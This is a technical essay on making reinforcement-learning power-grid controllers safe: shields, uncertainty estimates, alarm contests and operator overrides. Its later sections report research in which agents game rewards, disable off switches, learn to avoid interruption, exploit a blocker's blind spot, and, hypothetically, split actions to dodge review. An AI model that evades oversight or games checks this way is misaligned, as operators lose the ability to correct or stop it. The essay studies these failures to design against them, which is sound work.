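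In the earlier example of two parallel lines, doing nothing, the obvious fallback, leads to the loss of both. Suppose redispatch can cut the 90 MW transfer by 10 MW per step. The first line's loading then falls from 1.2 to 1.07 after one step and to 0.93 after two, soon enough to save the line. But a shield with a loading limit of 1 rejects the redispatch because the line is still overloaded after the first step, and does nothing instead.

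A shield should therefore test its fallback like any other action. When every option exceeds the limit, it should at least compare them. The barrier condition with η = 0.25 handles this case better than a fixed limit. At a loading of 1.2, the margin is −0.2, so the condition requires the next loading to be at most 1.15. Redispatch meets this requirement, but doing nothing does not.

### Requiring a route back

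A more cautious shield would permit an action only if the controller could still return the grid to a secure state afterwards. Let *G* be the set of secure states, for example those with every line in service and below 90% loading. The permitted actions are then

$$A_{\text{return}}(s) = \{\,a : \text{one plan leads from } f(s,a) \text{ to } G \text{ under every forecast in } \mathcal{F}, \text{ and no line trips}\,\}$$

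where ℱ is a set of plausible forecasts for demand and wind. The same plan has to work for all of them, for the reason Moldovan and Abbeel gave with the jammed breakers.

Suppose a line has a loading of 1.04 at 16:00, and demand will peak at 18:00:

| Action at 16:00 | Highest loading at 16:05 | Highest loading at 18:00 without further action | Way back | One-step check | Return check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
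| Open line X | 0.85 | 1.08 | None | Permits | Rejects |
| Split a substation | 0.94 | 1.10 | Redispatch from 17:30, then rejoin the substation at night | Permits | Permits |
| Do nothing | 1.04 | Line has tripped | None | Rejects | Rejects |

A controller that picks the action with the lowest loading in a one-step check opens line X. By 18:00, the voltages at the line's two ends are too far out of phase for operators to close it. The only generator that could have relieved the overload sent its power through line X, so redispatch no longer helps. The return check rejects opening the line and allows the substation split instead, even though the split gives less relief at first.

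The return check also provides a better fallback than doing nothing. The shield can store the plan it found for each action it permits, and the controller follows that plan if the shield finds no acceptable new action at the next step. EnliteAI's tree search already looked for ways back to a safe state, but it used them to choose actions during training, not to veto actions in operation.

The extra computing is manageable if designers prepare a few standard return plans. Testing 25 actions with ten plans and ten forecasts over two hours takes 60,000 simulated steps, or about 49 seconds on the laptop. If *G* also required N-1 security, checking every end state on the 118-substation grid would add more than six minutes. That is too slow for a decision every five minutes without a faster solver. The return plan for the split substation takes until night, so a two-hour test would have to accept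 a secure state with the substation still split.

This guarantee would cover only the forecasts in ℱ and equipment that works as simulated. If the wind drops further than in any of the ten forecasts, or the generator does not respond at 17:30, the stored plan can fail too.

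## How can a controller tell that it is unsure and call the operator?

A stored plan can fail if the forecasts or the simulator behind it are wrong, so a cautious controller also needs to measure how far it can trust them. Some uncertainty is about the future. At noon, nobody knows whether a wind farm will produce 300 or 500 MW at six o'clock, and more training can't change that. A second kind, model uncertainty, comes from gaps in the controller's training. If a storm takes out three lines and the controller has trained only on single outages, its predictions may be badly wrong even with a perfect weather forecast.

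A controller can deal with an uncertain future by keeping a margin or waiting for a better forecast. But when its model is unreliable, any margin it calculates is unreliable too, so it is safer to hand the decision to the operator.

### Estimating uncertainty about the future

The most direct method is to simulate an action under many forecasts. If a line overloads in 8 of 100 scenarios, the estimated risk of an overload is 8%. The scenarios have to preserve the correlations between forecast errors at different places. Suppose each of two wind farms typically misses its forecast by 50 MW. If the errors are independent, the total typically misses by about 71 MW, but if the same weather front causes both errors, the total misses by 100 MW.

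A controller can also learn the spread of outcomes from experience. Ordinary RL estimates only the average return of an action. Distributional RL estimates several points of the whole range, such as the return that an action falls short of in 5% of cases. To learn the point *q* at level τ, training minimises

$$\max\big(\tau\,(R - q),\ (\tau - 1)(R - q)\big)$$

averaged over the observed returns *R*. With τ = 0.05, an overestimate costs 19 times as much as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes *q* down to the 5% level. Suppose one action always keeps the grid running for six days, while another usually manages seven but causes an immediate blackout one time in seven. Both average six days. Their 5% points are six days and zero.

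Even current demand is partly uncertain, because measurements contain errors. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, trained PPO controllers on a simplified grid and then gave them either a plain demand forecast, a forecast corrected with measurements, or the true demand. The correction raised the controllers' return, bringing it closer to their return with the true demand. The correction helped more when demand was more uncertain than in training.

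### Estimating what the model does not know

A common way to estimate model uncertainty is to train several networks separately and see whether they agree. Suppose five networks predict the highest line loading after each of two actions:

| Action | Five predictions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split substation 12 | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Split substation 40 | 0.70, 0.82, 0.83, 1.05, 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

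The means are equal, but the networks have evidently seen too little of the second action to agree about it. If each network *i* predicts both a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i² for the loading, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{the future}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{the model}}$$

where *K* is the number of networks and μ̄ is the average of their means.

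Agreement among the networks is weak evidence that an action is safe when they all learned from the same simulator. In Grid2Op, for example, the environment manages voltage, so five networks trained there could all agree on an action that would cause an overvoltage on a real grid.

RTE has developed automatic controllers that manage congestion in individual zones. *Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators* (2025) describes how to test them faster using a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. The model replaces the slow simulator only where the uncertainty of its prediction is low enough.

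Other detectors ignore the predictions and check whether the grid's state *x* resembles the training data. One measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - m)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - m)}$$

where *m* is the average training state and Σ describes how the measurements vary together. Suppose two neighbouring lines each have an average loading of 0.60, a standard deviation of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.95. If both rise to 0.75, the distance is 1.5. If one rises to 0.75 and the other falls to 0.45, it is 9.5, although neither loading is unusual by itself. An unfamiliar state need not be dangerous, however. Demand on a very quiet holiday could trigger the detector when the grid has plenty of spare capacity.

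Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a guarantee. Designers run the controller's predictor on *n* cases that it did not train on and record how far the actual loading exceeded each prediction. They sort these errors and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin *q*. Then

$$\Pr\big(\rho \le \hat\rho + q\big) \ \ge\ 1 - \alpha$$

With 999 cases and α = 1%, *q* is the 990th smallest error. If *q* is 0.06 and the predicted loading is 0.90, the actual loading is at most 0.96 with 99% probability. This guarantee holds for any predictor, but it assumes that new cases come from the same mixture of situations as the old ones.

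### Turning an estimate into caution

A pessimistic controller ranks actions by a bad outcome instead of the average one. For the two splits above, it could add two standard deviations to the mean, which gives 0.93 for substation 12 and 1.20 for substation 40. The network that Dogoulis and Cordy use to shortlist actions gives only one prediction for each action, so it would rank these two equally. A drawback of pessimism is that controllers have usually practised doing nothing more often than any other action, so it can look like the safest choice simply because the networks' predictions for it agree.

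The controller can also use a wider margin when it is less certain. With a conformal margin of 0.06, it would act when the forecast loading exceeded 0.94 instead of 1. But the controllers that van der Sar and colleagues trained at a high activation threshold did badly at a low one, so designers would have to train the controller with the wider margin.

Waiting helps only when better information will arrive in time. Suppose a line may overload at 18:00 and the remedy is a 60 MW redispatch, which takes 15 minutes at 4 MW a minute. The controller can wait for a new wind forecast at 17:30 and still have time to act. If the uncertainty is about the model rather than the wind, waiting uses up time that an operator could spend studying the problem.

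The remaining option is deferral, in which another decision-maker takes over:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi(s_t) & \text{if } U(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \le \kappa \\ \text{fallback} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*U* is the estimated model uncertainty and κ is a threshold. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies this rule to a local distribution network, with the threshold set using data that the policy was not trained on. The fallback is an optimiser that uses explicit equations for the network and its equipment limits. It does not depend on training data, but it plans only one period ahead, so it might use up an option that the grid needs later.

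In some industries, the fallback can be a shutdown. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) advises operators to trigger a safety barrier rather than hold back when a prediction about a hydrogen leak is very uncertain. A power grid has no equivalent barrier, which is one reason to call an operator early.

### The 2021 alarm

In the 2021 L2RPN competition, RTE let controllers call the operator. Marot (2022) explains in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* that controllers were improving but still far from perfect, and operators would not trust one that worked alone. Entrants' controllers ran a grid of 36 substations for 24 test weeks, while an opponent disconnected one of ten lines about once a day for two to eight hours. At any step, the controller could send an alarm naming one of three areas of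 the grid.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* gives the rules:

- **Time window.** An alarm counted if the controller sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The ideal was 35 minutes, or seven steps.
- **Attention budget.** Each alarm cost one point of the operator's attention. The budget grew by 1.5 points a day up to a maximum of three, so one alarm took 16 hours to earn back.
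- **Area.** An alarm that named the wrong area earned two thirds of the points.
- **Score.** A week without a blackout earned 100 points. A blackout without a valid alarm cost 200. If there were several valid alarms, the best one counted.
- **Weight.** The alarm made up 30% of the total score and operating cost the other 70%.

For a valid alarm sent *m* minutes before the blackout, the paper prints a score that falls in a straight line on either side of 35 minutes. The scores it lists for individual weeks fit a squared formula instead:

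$$100\left(1 - \Big(\frac{m - 35}{25}\Big)^{2}\right) \times F$$

where *F* is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. An alarm 40 minutes ahead in the wrong area thus earned 64 points.

The top three teams decided when to send an alarm in different ways. The winner, Xd_silly, searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and sent an alarm only if it found none. It then waited at least three steps before sending another. SupremaciaChina, in second place, looked for overloads and disconnected lines and left at least five steps between alarms. It also had a neural network that estimated how appropriate an alarm was, and could send one when the estimate passed 70%. EnliteAI, in third place, used its tree search. Van der Sar and colleagues note that this search already looks ahead, so it can reveal a critical situation early.

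The published results for the top two allow a closer comparison. The last two rows are averages worked out from their scores in individual weeks:

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score, all weeks | 55 | 41 |
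| Alarm score, weeks with a blackout | −34 | −77 |

A controller that completed the same 16 weeks without sending an alarm would have scored zero, so the alarms helped. But if the squared formula is right, only one of the nine valid alarms was for the right area, while random guessing would have got about three right.

In six of the seven missed blackouts, the last alarm came two steps before the end, just too late to count. The simulator also disconnects a line after two steps of overload, so a controller that waits for an overload before it looks for trouble will often be too late. In the seventh, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes ahead, ran out of budget, and then made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout. Xd_silly got past the same point with four actions, kept the grid running until 95 minutes before the end of the week, and sent a valid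 alarm before it failed.

The organisers also tested simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios, using two controllers that both failed to complete any of them. One rule sent an alarm when a line was out and another was overloaded. It gave valid warning of 14 blackouts for the controller that did nothing, but only 10 for the one that tried many remedies in simulation. Simulating in advance the loss of each line that could be attacked raised these figures to 21 and 13. An active controller's failures are harder to predict because it solves many of the problems that trigger the alarm, and each false alarm uses up budget.

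### What the budget encourages

Without a budget, the best strategy in 2021 would have been to send an alarm at every step, since one would always fall 35 minutes before the blackout. The budget prevented this, but an alarm earned points only if a blackout followed, and no operator was there to act on it. The controller therefore did best by saving its limited alarms for blackouts it could not avoid, although a real operator gains most from a warning about a blackout that can still be avoided.

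The rules could reward a deliberate blackout. If a controller expects to fail within a few hours but cannot tell when, it could send an alarm and cause the blackout itself 35 minutes later. It would then get an alarm score of 100 instead of risking −200. The alarm score has a weight of 30%, so the difference is worth 90 points. Keeping the grid running all week at ordinary cost earned only about 56 points from the operating part of the score. The organisers looked for this behaviour in the top two entries and found none.

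### The 2023 alert

The 2023 Île-de-France contest asked a more specific question. Instead of predicting when it would fail, the controller named the individual lines whose loss it did not expect to handle. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* contains a default reward for training a controller to do this, which it calculates once for each attack:

| | Alert on the line before the attack | No alert |
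|---|---|---|
| Grid survives the next hour | −1 | 1 |
| Blackout within the hour | 2 | −10 |

Let *p* be the probability that losing the line would cause a blackout within the hour. The expected reward is 3*p* − 1 with an alert and 1 − 11*p* without one, so the controller should send an alert when

$$3p - 1 > 1 - 11p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{7}$$

or about 14%. This makes constant alerts unprofitable without any budget. If a controller survives 95% of attacks, constant alerts earn an average of −0.85 per attack, no alerts earn 0.45, and perfect alerts earn 1.05.

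A controller earns 2 points for correctly predicting a blackout and 1 for an ordinary survival. Completing the episode adds 1 point, so surviving the last attack and finishing also earns 2, which offsets the apparent incentive to fail on purpose. However, the reward doesn't penalize alerts on lines that the opponent never attacks, so a controller could keep a long list of alerts on an operator's screen all week.

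The contest's scoring code (RTE, 2023) limited a week's alert score to no lower than −300. Artelys's lead on alerts put it ahead of its nearest rival and was worth three points in the total score. The third-placed entry scored 46.55 for its alerts.

A later controller described in *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* did worse on 208 weeks from the same contest. Its three versions completed 135, 149 and 150 weeks, with alert scores of 35.07, 42.94 and 44.61. The alert scores rose with the number of weeks completed, which suggests that they partly measure how well a controller runs the grid, not only how well it predicts its own failures.

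A controller can send good alerts without learning when to do so. RTE (2023) also provides an example controller that simulates the loss of each attackable line and sends alerts for the worst cases. The operator gets the result of a partial N-1 check, but the simulation leaves out the actions a better controller would take after the loss.

### What an operator needs from an alarm

The 2021 window is based on the assumption that an operator who gets less than 10 minutes' warning has no time to study the problem. How much warning is enough depends on the remedy. If an operator receives an alarm 35 minutes ahead and spends 20 minutes on a study, the 15 minutes left are just enough for the 60 MW redispatch described above. Starting a cold power plant takes hours, so the alarm would have to come much earlier to allow that. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes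 operators who ideally anticipate congestion a few hours ahead.

In that description, the operator receives a recommended action, its predicted effect and the controller's confidence in it. The operator can accept the action, ask for an explanation, or use simulation to look for another remedy. An alarm would be even more useful if it also included the line at risk, the remedies the controller had already tried, and the latest time at which each remaining remedy would work.

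Too few alarms can also cause trouble. *Learning to run a power network with trust* warns that operators who rarely have to step in may lose track of the grid and not know where the problem is when the controller calls them.

A learned failure detector can provide some of this warning. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) presents models trained on about 40,000 failures by three controllers on the 118-substation grid. The models predict whether the grid will survive or fail in 5, 15 or 25 minutes, and they distinguish imminent failure from survival with 87% accuracy. They would probably raise too many false alarms in a control room. A model that wrongly predicted failure in 13% of safe steps would raise about 260 false alarms a week. The 87% accuracy was also measured on data with many failures, whereas almost every step on a real grid is safe.

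### Confident and wrong

A controller's confidence is least reliable in the states where detecting uncertainty matters most. Rare states contribute little to the training error, so a network can fit common states well and extrapolate badly to rare ones. Faulty data can also make a dangerous grid look ordinary. If a sensor fails and keeps reporting a loading of 0.7, a detector of unfamiliar states will miss the fault because the reading looks normal.

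A predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that a blackout follows about 10% of the time when it predicts a 10% risk. The usual measure sorts predictions into groups with similar probabilities and averages the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{predicted probability}_b\,\big|$$

where *n_b* of the *n* predictions fall in group *b*. An average like this can hide exactly the failures that matter:

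| | Cases | Predicted blackout risk | Actual blackout risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 99,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Storms | 1,000 | 1% | 20% |

The predictor underestimates the risk in storms by a factor of 20, even though its calibration error is only 0.19 percentage points, and storms cause two thirds of the blackouts. Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because a margin that holds in 99% of all cases can fail in every storm.

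Designers should therefore measure calibration separately for storms, multiple outages, unusual layouts and the states that a detector finds least familiar. They can also calculate a separate conformal margin for each, although a 99% margin needs at least 99 cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk of a blackout is below 1% takes about 300 independent tests with no blackouts, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, because the upper limit on the risk after *n* such tests is about 3/*n*. Successive five-minute steps of one storm do not count as independent tests.

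Simulated storms can supply these numbers, but calibration in one simulator may not carry over to another, let alone to a real grid. In part of the 2023 contest, controllers were moved to a more realistic simulator that entrants had not seen. Artelys' combined score for operation and renewable energy fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then recovered to 63.29 after retraining. That part of the contest did not score alerts, so the results don't show whether the controller's warnings remained reliable when its performance dropped.

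## How can operator override be built into training?

Once a controller has called the operator, the operator may reject or change its actions, and a controller that keeps training will learn something from this. What it learns depends on the form of the override and on whose action produced the result:

| Form of override | What the operator does | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each proposal before anything happens | The controller if accepted, inaction if rejected |
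| Replacement | Carries out a different action | The operator |
| Interruption | Stops the controller for a while and lets a fixed fallback run | The fallback |
| Takeover | Runs the grid by hand, perhaps for hours | The operator |

When operators stop a controller, the grid keeps whatever layout the controller left behind, so a stop button is not enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent's actions, using mechanisms that are outside the agent's reasoning and that it cannot tamper with.

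### Crediting the right action

Suppose a line is overloaded and the controller proposes opening a second line, which would cause a blackout worth −100 points. The operator splits a substation instead, the grid survives, and the reward is 10. A simple learning program keeps an estimated value *Q* for each action and updates it with

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big(R - Q(a)\big)$$

where *R* is the reward and α, the step size, is 0.5. Both estimates start at zero. If the same thing happens three times, the result depends on which action the log names:

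| | Value of opening the line | Value of splitting the substation |
|---|---|---|
| Log names the proposal | 8.75 | 0 |
| Log names the executed action | 0 | 8.75 |
| True value | −100 | 10 |

When an operator replaces a dangerous switching action with a safe one, training should not credit the good outcome to the action the controller proposed. Otherwise the controller learns to prefer the dangerous action, as it would with a shield that replaces actions, and each good decision by the operator strengthens that preference. The controller could then cause a blackout the first time it runs without an operator watching.

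Recording the executed action avoids this, but the controller learns nothing directly about its proposal to open the line, because nobody has seen what that would do. If its estimate for opening the line had started at 12 instead of zero, it would keep proposing that action forever, since the value of the split never rises above 10. A simulator can supply the missing result by trying the rejected action on a copy of the grid. Otherwise, the training program can subtract a penalty for the rejection.

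PPO cannot simply learn from the operator's choices, because it assumes that the current policy chose every action in its data. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning and soft actor-critic, can learn from actions that someone else chose.

### Learning as though nobody will interrupt

Overrides can also change what a controller learns about the situations that lead to them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This cuts the average reward for an outdoor box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change its task.

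They model an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{fallback}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here *I*(*s*) indicates whether someone calls for an interruption in state *s*, and θ_t is the probability that the system obeys. A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, π still approaches the policy that would be best if no interruption happened again. The controller then has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

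Whether an algorithm has this property can depend on one term in its update. Q-learning and a similar algorithm, Sarsa, both estimate an action's value from the reward *r* and the value of what comes next:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{executed}})$$

Suppose an action leads to a state where the controller's best next move is worth 10, but an operator always interrupts and runs a fallback worth 2. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.99, Q-learning values the action at 9.9 and Sarsa values it at 1.98. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid states in which operators interrupt, and it would also learn to disable the interruption if it could. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by updating it with the action its own policy would have chosen next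 instead of the one the operator imposed.

### Which algorithms ignore, adapt to or resist an override?

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to any rule that changes a controller's actions, including a shield. In one of their tests, the controller can do a task in a simulation or in reality. Its reward is flawed, so cheating always earns one point more than doing the task properly. If the controller chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy and aborts the real task if the policy cheats in the simulation. A second test checks whether the controller disables an off switch that stands between it and its goal.

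| Algorithm | Response to overrides | Supervised task | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | Tries to cheat in reality and is stopped every time | Leaves it on |
| Repaired Sarsa | Ignores them | Same as Q-learning | Leaves it on |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Ignores them now but avoids them later | Cheats in the simulation, where nobody intervenes | Disables it |
| Evolution strategies | Adapts fully | Behaves well when simulated, then cheats in reality | Disables it |

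Evolution strategies earned the most reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa arguably preferable, because these two algorithms' failed attempts to exploit a flaw in the reward reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

Two popular ways to train grid controllers are not safely interruptible. Baidu's winning L2RPN entry used evolution strategies, which would probably have adapted to overrides if its training had included any. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, as not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be fixed.

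The proofs also rest on assumptions that a grid does not meet. They cover small problems in which the program stores a separate value for every state and action, whereas grid controllers use neural networks. They also require the system to take every action in every state repeatedly, which is impossible if an operator always blocks the dangerous ones. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by letting the system ignore some interruptions, more often early in training. In one of their schedules, with its constant set to 1, the system ignores one interruption in ten at the hundredth visit to a state and one in a hundred at the ten-thousandth. Ignoring interruptions is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a live grid.

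Ignoring all modifications to an agent's actions also has a drawback. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a bottle of whisky gives the agent a small reward and then makes many of its later moves random. A Q-learning agent drinks it because it assumes that its later moves will work as intended. A grid controller trained this way could learn to rely on a breaker that often jams. Designers can avoid this by logging equipment failures and operator interventions differently. If a breaker jams, the log should record the controller's command as the action, so that the controller learns that the command is unreliable, but if an operator intervenes, the log should record the operator's action instead.

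### Ways to train with overrides

| Design | What the training program does | Tested with real people? | Tested on a grid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated override | Lets a program replace some actions, as an operator might | No | Yes |
| Demonstration | Stores corrections as examples to imitate | Yes, on robots | Only with a simulated operator |
| Cost | Penalises actions that lead to an override | Yes, in a driving simulator | Only with a simulated operator |
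| Predicted rejection | Trains a second network to block what a person would block | Yes, on Atari games | Apparently not |
| Readiness for takeover | Penalises states that leave the operator too little time | No | Apparently not |

The idle and recovery rules in RL2Grid are simulated overrides, since Marchesini and colleagues designed them to imitate operators' actions. Such rules are inexpensive to run and aren't limited by fatigue, but they can only make corrections a designer has already specified.

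Operator demonstrations provide training data from the situations in which the controller goes wrong. In *PAKT* (2026), a person holds down a button to pause a robot's policy and then guides its arm by hand. The program adds the corrections to both its store of demonstrations and its RL data. A grid version could store each action an operator substitutes, together with the state of the grid at that moment.

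A controller that learns only from corrections may come to need them. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, had people supervise a simulated car and take the wheel when necessary. Their method needs no reward from the simulator. It raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers that of the action the person rejected. By itself this can teach the car to head for the edge of the road, because a person then takes over and drives well. They therefore add a cost at the first step of each takeover:

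$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n^{\top} a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}$$

where *a_n* is the controller's action and *a_h* the person's. The cost is zero if the two point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite.

*HAIM-DRL* (2024), which builds on this method, shows how much it matters to train the car to need fewer takeovers. The car completed 2% of its test drives without any mechanism to reduce takeovers, compared with 85% for a version that had the mechanism but lacked another component. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) instead limits the number of interventions per episode and enforces the limit with the Lagrangian method.

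The formula would need changing for a grid because it compares only the direction of the controller's and operator's actions. If the controller orders a 100 MW shift between two generators and the operator cuts it to 20 MW, the direction is the same, so the penalty is zero and the controller learns nothing about acting conservatively. Switching actions have no direction. For redispatch, designers could base the penalty on the difference in megawatts, and for switching, on the difference in how long the actions take to undo.

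### Learning to predict a rejection

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a way to gradually hand the operator's job to a neural network. Two of the researchers watched RL programs play Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked every move that would lead to an outcome they had defined as a catastrophe. The program received a penalty for each blocked move. The network, called the blocker, then learned to imitate the researchers' decisions and supervised the rest of the training.

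In two games, the players learned well without a catastrophe. In the third, Road Runner, an early blocker worked until the player found a corner of the screen where the blocker failed to detect danger. Dying there earned extra points, and the death rate rose almost to the level without supervision. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their own labels and retrained the blocker, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision.

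The blocker was still needed after training with penalties. In Pong, a trained player attempted a catastrophic move about once in 80 episodes, because continued training made it forget what it had learned. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both learning and the random choice of moves. A grid controller that keeps learning in service would need its blocker permanently.

The main obstacle is the human time needed, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

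$$\text{time per decision} \times \text{decisions per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}$$

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. Suppose a grid operator needs 30 seconds to judge a proposal, one proposal in 1,000 is unacceptable, and the blocker again needs 120 examples of these. The operator would have to spend 1,000 hours judging proposals, about half a working year. Designers could shorten this by showing operators mostly stressed grids, where bad proposals are more common.

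The experiment also used only catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment. An operator who reviews a substation split at noon may not be able to foresee that it will cause an overload at seven that evening.

### Keeping the grid ready for a takeover

Safe interruptibility has a drawback on a grid, because a controller that plans as though nobody will interrupt it may start a sequence that is dangerous to abandon. Baidu's controller sometimes made three to five switching changes in a row, and an operator who stopped such a sequence after the second change could leave the grid in a worse state than before the first. Orseau and Armstrong recognise a related problem with scheduled interruptions, which the controller should prepare for, and write that this may require a completely different solution.

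One possibility is a cost for leaving the operator too little time:

$$c(s) = \max\big(0,\ T_{\text{need}} - T_{\text{left}}(s)\big)$$

*T*_left is the time until the first line trips if the controller stops acting in state *s*, and *T*_need is the time an operator needs to respond. If the operator needs 20 minutes for a study and 15 for redispatch, *T*_need is 35 minutes. A state in which a line would trip after 25 minutes is 10 minutes short, so the controller loses 10 points. The simulator can measure *T*_left on a copy of the grid, so training needs no actual interruptions. Even Q-learning, which ignores interruptions, would learn to avoid these states.

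### A voltage controller with a simulated operator

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, July 2026) combines several of these designs. Its controller switches capacitor banks, which raise the voltage, and sets the output of batteries on a 13-node local distribution network. It uses soft actor-critic with a Lagrangian penalty for voltages more than 5% from nominal.

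The "human" in this framework is a program, and no operators took part. At each step of training it works as follows:

1. It simulates the controller's proposal. If every voltage stays within the limits, the proposal goes ahead.
2. If not, it tries both positions of a nearby capacitor bank and keeps the better one.
3. If that is not enough, it adjusts the reactive power of the batteries, and then their active power.
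4. It carries out the corrected action and stores both that action and the rejected proposal for training.

The rejected proposal receives an artificially low reward:

$$r_{\text{rejected}} = \min\big(r_{\text{proposal}} - \kappa - \kappa' c,\ \ r_{\text{corrected}} - \Delta\big)$$

where *c* measures the voltage violation, κ is a fixed charge for needing a correction, κ′ weights the violation, and Δ is the smallest permitted gap. Suppose the proposal would have scored −2 and the correction −3, because it uses the batteries more. With κ = 1, κ′*c* = 0.5 and Δ = 1, the rejected proposal scores −4. The controller thus gets the information about its own choice that was missing from the earlier example. The training program also pulls the policy directly towards the corrected actions.

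Akter and Nazaripouya then tested the trained controllers for 50 simulated days without any corrections:

| Controller | Voltage readings outside limits | Power losses | Largest deviation from nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.82% | 11.0 kW | 7.5% |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 0.49% | 5.0 kW | 5.8% |
| SAC with Lagrangian penalty | 0.41% | 5.4 kW | 6.1% |
| Rule-based corrections in training, no Lagrangian penalty | 0.36% | 5.6 kW | 5.7% |
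| Full method | 0% | 4.4 kW | 4.9% |

The controller evidently kept what it had learned from the corrections after they stopped, unlike the controllers that came to depend on automatic reversion. But 50 days without a violation are compatible with violations on up to about 6% of days, and the largest deviation was just inside the 5% limit. The simulated operator also corrects only problems that a power-flow calculation can detect, so it is more like a shield than a person, who might know about a work crew or a faulty sensor.

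### Experts who correct a language model

In the other study, published in November, the experts did not override the controller at all. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, trained controllers to set generator outputs and voltages every hour at low cost. At regular intervals, a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the controller's latest action against operating rules written in ordinary language. The training reward was

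$$r_t = \beta\, r_{\text{grid}} + \alpha\, \Phi_t$$

where *r*_grid comes from the simulator, Φ_t is the most recent score, and β and α are weights. The program called for an expert when violations were severe or repeated, when scores stayed low, or when a score did not fit what had happened on the grid. The expert could correct the score or change the instructions for later scoring.

| Grid | Training | Limits violated | Operating cost |
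|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | Simulator reward only | 7.41% | 577 |
| | With language model | 4.26% | 555 |
| | With language model and experts | 2.53% | 613 |
| 118 buses | Simulator reward only | 9.61% | 212,000 |
| | With language model | 9.33% | 142,000 |
| | With language model and experts | 8.29% | 178,000 |

Expert corrections made the controllers more cautious and raised costs by 10% on the small grid and 25% on the large one, compared with the language model alone. The safety gain is clear only on the small grid. On the large grid, the improvement of about one percentage point is smaller than the reported standard deviation, and the best controller still broke one limit in twelve. Each result comes from a single random seed and ten test days.

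Tu and colleagues quote examples of expert feedback but do not report who the experts were, how many took part or how long they spent. Therefore, neither study shows how a grid controller learns when a real operator overrides its actions.

### Could a penalty teach a controller to avoid scrutiny?

The driving experiments suggest that the controller should be penalized for overrides, but a penalty also gives it a reason to avoid them. This applies even to Q-learning, because the theorem about ignoring interruptions assumes that they leave the reward unchanged. Suppose operators review every redispatch above 50 MW. A controller that loses points for each rejection could order 40 MW twice to avoid review.

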